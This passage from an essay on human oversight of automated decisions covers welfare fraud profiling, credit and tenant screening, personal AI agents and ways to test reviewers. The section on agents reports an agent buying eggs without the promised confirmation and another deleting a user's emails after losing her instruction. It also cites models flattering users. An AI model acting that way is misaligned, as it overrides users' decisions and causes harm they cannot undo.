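Part of the harm came before any investigator was involved. The government could keep a risk report for two years and pass it to the police or prosecutors on request, without having to tell the person. The court held that the report significantly affected private life even if no investigation followed. An investigator who clears someone can prevent an unjust penalty, but the government has already linked that person's files and labelled them a risk. The investigator also never meets the neighbours whose files the system linked but found nothing in.

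The analysts' check did not satisfy the court because their method was secret. An outsider could not tell whether they had removed every false alarm or kept the ones that fitted their prejudices. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would make biased links, for instance to poverty or an immigrant background. The government described the model as a simple decision tree but refused to disclose it, so the judges couldn't verify that description.

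No one independent had assessed a whole project before it began. Each public body considered only whether its own data were necessary. A steering group advised the minister, but its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

The government argued for secrecy because people who knew the warning signs could adjust their behaviour. This argument has some force, since a fraudster who knows that renting several garages in one neighbourhood will attract attention can rent them elsewhere. But it is only a reason to keep the model from the public, and an independent body could still have inspected it in confidence. The judgment seems to allow this, because the court objected to secrecy without compensating safeguards. The court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government should use new technology against it. It did not decide whether SyRI also broke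 the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

A human check can also intrude on private life. In 2005 a Dutch project compared the water use of people on social assistance with their registered living situation in 65 municipalities. A woman who uses very little water may be living with a partner she hasn't declared, or she may be spending most nights at her sick mother's house. An investigator can find out only by asking where she sleeps and with whom. More careful questioning makes her less likely to lose her benefit by mistake, but it also reveals more about her family.

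Similar systems are in use or under discussion elsewhere. Privacy International (2025) told a parliamentary inquiry that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had used an algorithm to pick people for fraud investigations and had announced plans in 2024 to explore scanning millions of bank accounts. Having an official examine each flagged account would not meet the objections in the Dutch case, because the scan would already have covered the accounts that were not flagged.

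### Refused a credit card, refused a home

A refusal of credit or housing can limit where and how someone lives. Hamburg's data protection regulator announced in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025) that it had fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit standing, and the company did not adequately explain why when they asked. It accepted the fine, which the regulator had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process. Berlin's regulator had earlier fined a bank €300,000 over a similar unexplained refusal, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

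Both fines were for failing to explain the decision. A company that automates its refusals and explains them well could avoid such a fine and still refuse the wrong people. Banks and online retailers estimate that about 6% of credit refusals are unjustified (Peters, 2024, *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten*). The estimate is rough, because a lender rarely finds out whether someone it turned away would have paid.

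A poor credit score can also affect several parts of a person's life. According to PPC Land, Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that the credit agency KSV1870 had unlawfully used automated scoring in the case of a customer rejected by an energy supplier. In Germany, a man could not rent a home or get insurance because of his score from SCHUFA, the agency in the EU's leading case on automated decisions. A court in Bremen awarded him €1,000, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. A reviewer at the insurance company could have sold him a policy, but only a correction at SCHUFA would also have helped him rent a home.

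A tenant-screening case in the United States shows how hard it can be to find the person responsible. *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (Menashi, 2026) recounts that Carmen Arroyo applied to change apartments in a building run by WinnResidential, a national property manager that screened applicants with CoreLogic's CrimSAFE software. The application for her disabled son, who was under her legal guardianship, failed because the software flagged a shoplifting charge. She later had the charge dismissed, according to Justia's *Landlord - Tenant Opinion Summaries*.

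*Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023) describes how WinnResidential's leasing staff refused a woman's son as a tenant without telling her why. They sent her to the screening company, CoreLogic, for the report. CoreLogic asked for a power of attorney and rejected the guardianship papers she sent instead. WinnResidential accepted her son only after she and a local housing group complained to the state's human rights commission.

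They also sued CoreLogic, and lost on appeal in February 2026. The judges did not exempt screening companies from the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, but held that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, according to MLex's *CoreLogic beats US claims over algorithmic report on appeal* (2026). Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability* (2026) notes that the landlord had chosen the criteria that CrimSAFE applied. The ruling is reasonable on those facts, but it gives little help to an applicant whose landlord sends her to the screening company for answers.

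The result may differ when the screening company devises the score itself. SafeRent, another such company, also argued that landlords made the final decision, but a judge let the discrimination claims against it proceed, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The settlement bars SafeRent from including its score in certain reports, such as those on applicants who use a housing voucher. It came too late for one of the plaintiffs, Mary Louis, who had already moved to a flat that cost $200 more in a less desirable area (Fortune, 2024).

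A reviewer at WinnResidential with the report, the guardianship papers and the authority to approve the application could have helped the Arroyos on the first day, by seeing within minutes that the flag was a poor reason to refuse this applicant. The reviewer would have had to learn about the son's disability, but his mother would surely have preferred telling one employee to going through a commission and two courts.

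### From suggesting to buying

A personal AI agent differs from a credit score because it works for the person whose choice is at stake. Suppose a woman asks an agent to arrange a weekend visit to her sister. The agent might show her three of forty trains and let her choose. It might pick one train, fill in her details and wait for her to confirm. It might also pay with her card and write to her sister that she will arrive at six. At each step the agent takes over more of the decision, and she may not notice when it stops asking for her approval.

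The agent may also pass that point without permission. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43 including delivery, although OpenAI had said that Operator would ask before completing a purchase.

*Algorithmic Autonomy in Data-Driven AI* (Wang and Pea, 2024) distinguishes agency, the capacity to act, from autonomy, the freedom to act on one's own values. The woman gains agency if an agent arranges a trip she would never have had time to plan, but she loses autonomy if it books the fastest train when she would have taken the slow one along the coast.

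Requiring her permission for each act is the most obvious way to keep the choice with her. This makes her the human in the loop, but each request takes time. Suppose the agent books the wrong thing 2% of the time and she would notice half of those mistakes if it asked. Asking about a €4 carton of milk saves her 4 cents on average, which is hardly worth ten seconds. Asking about a €300 ticket that she can't return saves her €3, but she has less attention left for that request if the agent also asks about the milk.

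She can instead set limits in advance, for example that the agent may spend up to €50 at a time and €200 a month, and may never write to her doctor. The monthly limit matters because the agent could otherwise make ten purchases of €49. These limits reduce the damage the agent can do, but it could still book the wrong train.

A limit is also more reliable if software outside the model enforces it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, said that an agent had started deleting her emails, although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. She said it had lost the instruction while condensing the record of a long session, and that she had to run to her computer to stop it. If the email program had denied the agent permission to delete anything, it could not have deleted the emails even after losing the instruction.

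A delay before irreversible acts gives the user time to object. The agent could hold a message for ten minutes, or a payment until the evening. If it goes ahead when she doesn't answer, she has to check her phone in time to stop it, but if it waits for her approval, she may miss a cheap fare. Waiting for approval seems the better default for deleting a file or sending an angry reply, because little is usually lost by doing either tomorrow.

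Undo works best for actions the agent can fully reverse, such as moving a file to the recycle bin or making a booking with free cancellation. It lets the user ignore hundreds of harmless actions and correct the few she dislikes. But she can't make her sister forget a message the agent sent, and a company that received her medical history from the agent may keep a copy.

### Approving by habit

All these arrangements depend on how users respond when an agent asks for permission. The best figures come from programming tools, where agents ask often. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. This does not show that users failed to read the requests, since the 7% they refused could include all of the bad ones or none. But Anthropic took the figure as a sign of fatigue, and users who approve more than nine in ten requests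 have little reason to expect the next one to be different.

Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each action to watching the agent work. This may be an improvement for a programmer who sees the work on the screen, but people can't watch an agent that answers their emails while they sleep.

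People who read a request can still make a bad decision. In a study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), 248 people used an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Participants could check and change the agent's plan before it acted, but they easily put too much trust in plans that merely looked plausible. A booking for the wrong Saturday, for instance, looks plausible unless the user checks her calendar.

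These results fit how people already treat their data. Wang and Pea cite a survey in which 81% of consumers worried about how companies use their data online, although many still consented without hesitation to companies collecting it. A similar gap between concern and behaviour is likely with agents, because a user who wants the train ticket sees the request mainly as an obstacle.

Another model can do some of the checking. Anthropic's alternative to constant approval requests is a classifier that blocks acts going beyond what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary acts. If these rates held for 10,000 acts of which 100 were bad, it would stop 83 of the bad ones and about 40 of the others. That is probably better than most users would do after a thousand requests, though 52 cases are a small sample and they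 all come from programming. The classifier also can't detect that its user would have liked the slow train. It therefore makes sense for software to block clear violations of the user's limits and for the user to make the few decisions that depend on what she wants.

### When the agent has bought the wrong thing

Under European consumer law, a person who buys something online from a business can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, and since 19 June 2026 traders have had to provide a cancellation function on their websites. The right applies whether the buyer or her agent placed the order. Exceptions include goods that spoil quickly and hotel rooms for fixed dates, and the right generally does not cover train or plane tickets. Fowler, whose agent bought eggs in the United States, could not have returned them even under the European rule, because eggs spoil quickly.

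American buyers have no general right to cancel an online purchase, so they usually depend on the shop's policy. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, automated agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The act sometimes lets a person cancel after making a mistake while using a shop's software, if the software gave no chance to correct it. It is less clear about mistakes made by the buyer's own agent. A bank must refund most unauthorised debit payments, but it could argue that a customer who gave an agent her card details had authorised whatever the agent bought.

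Buyers are therefore best protected when an agent orders goods for delivery and worst protected when it books travel, one of the tasks that companies most often use to advertise agents. An agent that takes the law into account would buy a returnable kettle without asking but wait for the buyer's permission before booking a non-refundable flight.

### Feeds and defaults

Social media feeds also choose for their users, though each choice is tiny. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that is not based on profiling. The AI Act's ban on manipulation would rarely cover an ordinary feed, because the ban applies only where there is significant harm.

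The option of a feed without profiling is of little use if the platform keeps switching it off. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep such a feed. Until then, the apps had returned to the profiled feed when users closed them or moved to another section. Usage figures from that period would therefore reflect people's willingness to keep reselecting the option more than their preference for it.

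It is also hard to infer what people want from how they behave after they switch. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, and those users spent substantially less time on the platforms. Meta could conclude that they liked the feed less, but they may also have found it easier to stop.

### Who should look

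In all of these cases, reviewers need information to be useful. The child welfare workers who overrode wrong risk scores in Pennsylvania could do so partly because they could open the family's records. But some people with access to records misuse it. The HmbBfDI statement that announced the credit card fine also lists six fines against employees of the police and other Hamburg authorities who had looked up private individuals in official databases without a work reason. A hospital employee paid a fine for reading a colleague's patient file. These cases don't show how often such misuse happens, but each additional reviewer is another person who could do it.

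An outside reviewer protects privacy best where an institution already holds the data and is using them against someone. For a system like SyRI, the reviewer could examine the model, the choice of neighbourhoods and the need for each category of data before the project started, without seeing any names. In SyRI's case, this would have met the court's main objections. Reviewing individual cases is more intrusive, so it makes sense to let the affected person decide when it happens, where possible. A refused tenant, for example, can decide whether to show her medical papers to get the flat. Because people under secret investigation cannot make that kind of choice, someone independent has to check the system on their behalf.

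An outside reviewer of a personal agent would usually do more harm than good. If an employee of the provider read the woman's messages to check the agent's replies, he would intrude on her correspondence and still not know whether she wanted to visit her sister, which only she can judge. The provider can test the agent on invented mailboxes and ask her to send in a conversation when something has gone wrong.

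The user's permission covers only her own privacy, however. To answer her sister, the agent has to read her sister's messages, which may discuss a divorce or an illness. The sister may not know that software reads them. The user can set a subject limit that keeps the agent out of family conversations, or have the agent disclose in its replies that it wrote them, so that her sister can decide what to tell it.

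## How organisations weaken oversight, and how it can be tested

Unlike the user of a personal agent, who can reject its suggestions without asking anyone, a reviewer in an office has a manager, a monthly workload and perhaps a contract due for renewal. Her employer can give her all the training and written authority the law requires and still organise her work so that she rarely uses them.

### Poland's 0.58%

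From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain that the profile depended on scored answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 after an interview. The software placed about a third of people in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes.

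Counsellors were free to change a profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, and about half had never done it. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so at that rate a counsellor would have changed one or two profiles in their entire caseload.

Agreeing with the software took less work than disagreeing. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, and a message highlighted in green reminded her that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from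 their superiors.

In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so the low figure does not mean that staff thought the results were good.

Counsellors could also influence the computer's score without overriding its decision. People could not see the list of possible answers, so the counsellor chose the one that seemed closest to what they had said. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person merely lacked an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. These choices never appeared in the record of overrides. The training materials allowed an override when a counsellor sensed that someone's attitude didn't match their answers. That would help to catch people who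 were gaming the interview, but it would do little for someone whom the software had wrongly judged to have poor job prospects.

Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against how the government had specified the data the system used, and the government decided to scrap it by December 2019. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, groups the influences on the counsellors' oversight into policy, organisational, professional and technological ones, and a better screen would have addressed only the technological ones.

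### Quotas, blame and missing files

Performance targets can discourage employees from overriding an automated system, even when the targets don't refer to overrides. Australia's Robodebt system, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. In principle, these employees had the power to override the system and understood it well enough to do so.

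Fear of blame can lead a sensible reviewer to confirm a decision that she believes is wrong. Suppose a recruiter thinks there is a 70% chance that a rejection is mistaken. If she overrides it and the candidate turns out badly, her manager will notice, so she runs a 30% risk of a reprimand. If she confirms it, the candidate goes elsewhere, and hardly anyone will find out if the rejection was mistaken. If one in 50 such mistakes comes to light, her risk is 70% of 2%, or 1.4%. With these numbers, she protects herself best by overriding only when she is more than 98% sure that the rejection is mistaken. If her manager examined one in five confirmed rejections closely enough to find the mistakes, she would need to be only about 83% sure. The manager could also, at no cost, stop reprimanding people for reasonable overrides.

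An employer can also withhold applicants' files from the reviewer. It may keep CVs in a system she can't log in to, or hire a contractor whose staff see only scores. Outside experts can face similar limits. The EDPS notes that when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review England's exam-grading algorithm in 2020, the Society met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. The regulator's own external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

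### Thirteen reviewers or three

Understaffing may be the simplest way to weaken oversight. If an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a month and a proper review takes 12 minutes, reviewing them all takes 2,000 hours. If each reviewer has 150 hours a month for this work, the organisation needs about 13 reviewers.

| Reviewers | Hours a month | Minutes per case if they review all 10,000 | Cases they can review at 12 minutes each |
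|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1,950 | 11.7 | 9,750 |
| 6 | 900 | 5.4 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 450 | 2.7 | 2,250 |
| 1 | 150 | 0.9 | 750 |

Three reviewers have 2.7 minutes per case. That is far more than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged, but it is probably enough to read a summary and too little to read a file. If every override needs a written justification that takes 12 minutes, and the reviewers override 4% of cases, the 400 justifications take 80 hours and reduce the time for each case to 2.2 minutes. A reviewer will also notice that justifying one override takes as long as reviewing more than four other cases.

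An organisation that can afford only three reviewers could have them review 2,250 of its 10,000 cases properly and treat the rest as automated decisions, with the legal safeguards that apply to them. Claiming to review all 10,000 seems worse, because most people then get no real review and may also lose those safeguards.

Organisations can often afford the full number of reviewers. If a reviewer costs 6,000 euros a month, employing 13 adds about 8 euros to the cost of each decision, compared with about 2 euros for three. Eight euros is very little for a decision about a mortgage or a dismissal, but a lot for one about a blocked card payment of 20 euros.

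### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that better staffing would not solve the problem. Green surveyed 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green interprets the research as showing that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expects of them. Green argues that the policies also do harm by making it acceptable for governments to adopt systems that nobody would trust without a human check.

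Green cites a Wisconsin court that let judges use risk scores as long as the scores were not the determinative factor. The court worried that the scores could be wrong or biased, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with this. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence. If scores are supposed to improve sentences, they have to change some of them, and the court should have asked whether they were good enough to do so.

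Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people with the least control. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The officers had clearly investigated badly, but they had not chosen to buy the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

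The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, Elish also says that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute, and gives an Air France crash as an example. Office work rarely involves emergencies, but reviewers can also accumulate blame there. Each of the three reviewers above signs about 3,333 decisions a month. If 5% of the system's outputs are wrong and she catches 40% of those, she signs about 100 mistakes a month.

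Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in two stages before using it. First, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. Some uses would be ruled out entirely. For the rest, an algorithm should have a smaller role the less trustworthy it is and the more the decision depends on individual discretion. An agency that plans to rely on human oversight would have to show by experiment that the oversight works, first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use the system. Second, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could reject it. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

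The main strength of this proposal is that it makes the agency produce the evidence, which an agency can do more easily than a rejected claimant. The experiments would have to copy real working conditions. A test in which Polish counsellors had half an hour per person and no green warning would have shown much better oversight than the job centres ever achieved. Even a realistic test lasts only days or weeks, so it may miss the habits that reviewers develop over years. Waiting for proof can also do harm. If the child protection agency had held back its risk score, for example, more children might have gone to hospital with injuries. However, that agency's randomised trial is close to the kind of evidence Green wants, and it shows that an agency can collect it.

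### What an imperfect reviewer still provides

A reviewer who misses most mistakes can still be useful. If 500 of the 10,000 decisions are wrongful refusals and she catches only 5% of them, she still helps 25 people a month whom the software would have turned away. This is a gain as long as her wrong overrides do less harm than her correct ones prevent. An official who has signed a decision can also answer a letter, explain herself in court and correct an obvious mistake without waiting for a new version of the software. Green does not want algorithms to run without people either.

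This is a good reason to keep someone whom the affected person can reach. It is a much weaker reason to adopt a doubtful system, because 475 wrongful refusals remain after the 25 corrections. It also doesn't settle who should take responsibility for those refusals. A reviewer can fairly answer for how she used her 2.7 minutes, but the manager who hired three people instead of 13 should answer for how little time she had.

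Green and his critics both concentrate on the reviewer and the system. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on the people around the reviewer, including her colleagues, the system's developers and those affected by her decisions. A professional who sees a precise-looking score may not ask a colleague for a second opinion. A chatbot is a poor substitute for that colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did this.

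Banks offers a theory and no measurements, but an employer could try it without taking much staff time. If 13 reviewers spent an hour together each week on difficult cases, they would use about 56 hours a month in total, under 3% of their working time. A recruiter who had noticed that the software counted training as unemployment could then tell the other twelve, and one of them could tell the developer.

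### Override logs and timing data

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously and rigorously assess whether human control works. Override logs are the easiest evidence to obtain, since many systems already keep them.

An override rate doesn't by itself show how many of the software's mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers at each of two offices override 50 of 10,000 decisions, a rate of 0.5%, and all 50 overrides are right. If the software made 60 mistakes at the first office and 1,000 at the second, the first office's reviewers missed 10 and the second's missed 950. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are catching mistakes either, since a reviewer who overrides decisions at random can also have one.

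An auditor can learn more from the log by comparing reviewers who receive similar cases. If one overrides 4% and another 0.1%, at least one of them is probably doing the job badly. The auditor can also check whether overrides tend to help or harm the people concerned. Green suggests looking for differences between racial groups. A manager can game the log by telling staff to override a few trivial cases each week. Staff can also adjust the answers that go into the software, as the Polish counsellors did, instead of overriding its output.

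The Polish case also shows that keeping the log can make reviewers timid, which is the problem it is meant to detect. An auditor outside the reviewers' line of management should therefore hold the individual records, and managers should see only totals.

Timing data can show that some reviews were too short to be thorough. In December 2014 the average profiling interview in Poland lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Long times are much weaker evidence, because a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it, though an inspector can compare the recorded times with the payroll.

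### Planted errors and blind second decisions

An organisation can directly measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by adding invented cases with wrong outputs to their queue and counting how many they correct. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If reviewers correct 40 of 100 planted errors, their true correction rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The invented cases must look real to the reviewers, but the organisation has to make sure that no letter about them goes out to a real person.

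The result also helps to estimate how many real mistakes get through. Suppose an independent panel examines the month's overrides and finds that 200 were right. If reviewers catch 40% of errors, those 200 are 40% of the total, so the system made about 500 errors and 300 got past the reviewers. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers catch only 20% of real errors, the system made about 1,000 errors and 800 got through.

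An organisation that wants a flattering result will therefore plant easy errors. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people caught most of the mistyped digits but missed most of the errors that broke the reporting rules. A manager can also tell staff in advance which week the test will take place. Even an honest test can't show whether people would catch a kind of error that nobody thought to plant. The employer whose software counted training as unemployment could have tested for that fault only if it had already known about it.

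Blind second decisions can find faults that nobody expected. A second reviewer decides a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose she disagrees with the software in 12% of 300 cases, while the regular reviewers, who see its output, disagree in 1%. The gap suggests that the output sways the regular reviewers or that they aren't really reviewing. Someone with more time then has to examine the 36 disagreements to find out who is right, because a good system may make fewer mistakes than she does. At 12 minutes each, the 300 decisions take 60 hours, or 3% of the 2,000 hours needed to review every case.

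The organisation can game this test by choosing simple cases or a friendly second reviewer. Someone who has worked with the system for years may also reproduce its judgments without seeing them. An outsider should therefore choose the cases, and at least some second reviewers should never have used the system.

### Outcomes of appeals

Appeals reveal mistakes that only the affected person could notice, such as a criminal record that belongs to someone else. They don't show a system's error rate, because the people who appeal are seldom typical of everyone affected. An organisation can also improve its apparent record by making it harder to appeal, or by settling the strongest cases informally before they count as appeals. In Poland, this evidence was scarce from the start because the profiling rules gave people no way to appeal against their profile, although many complained through administrative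 law.

An organisation can get a fairer estimate of how many refusals are wrong by reopening a random sample, including refusals nobody appealed, and asking the people affected for their side. If 10 of 200 turn out to be wrong, the true share is probably between 3% and 9%. The review also benefits the people in the sample more than most audits would, because their cases are reconsidered.

### What regulators will look at

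The EDPB announced on 11 November 2026 that its 2027 coordinated action, in which national data protection authorities look into the same topic, would cover automated decision-making in recruitment. The authorities will concentrate on tools that screen candidates, and on the GDPR right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. Participation is voluntary, so employers in some countries may not be contacted. Participating authorities will presumably have to ask what recruiters do with a tool's score, since this determines whether a rejection is solely automated. The EDPB has not said that authorities will measure how many of a tool's mistakes recruiters catch.

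The ICO has already conducted a similar inquiry into British employers and found that they could not consistently show how they kept hiring managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. It also cited a survey of 1,000 recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations, which have since committed to improving their practices. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO expects employers to test regularly for biased outputs and suggests that they consider doing so monthly. These tests would check the software, but an employer could pass them all even if a manager never opened the low-scoring applications.

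Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes guidance from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, with examples and questions meant to ensure that human intervention is more than symbolic. Reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An employer could use such questions to design a blind test, but the guidance does not set a pass mark for reviewers.

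Duties to publish are weaker still, as neither the GDPR nor the AI Act makes a company publish how often its reviewers override a system, how long they take or how many errors they catch. New York City's audits cover the tool's selection rates but not the recruiter. Spain now requires employers to inform staff about workplace algorithms and to answer requests from existing workers within 30 working days (Rijo, 2026, *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*). This information about the software is useful, but workers would also need to know whether anyone checks it.

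*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, proposes assessments before use, periodic audits and mandatory incident reporting for AI systems in British public bodies. It also proposes that approval of systems with a high risk to human rights should expire after a time. Test results could then affect whether a system stays in use, because a legislature could refuse to renew approval if the system's reviewers had caught only five of 100 planted errors.

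Publishing the detailed results of planted tests could help organisations train their staff to pass them. The number of decisions in a month and the hours people spent reviewing them are simpler figures and would be harder to misuse. If an organisation reported 10,000 decisions and 450 hours, anyone could work out that each decision received an average of 2.7 minutes of review. An organisation might exaggerate the hours, but an inspector could check them more easily than judge whether somebody's involvement was meaningful.
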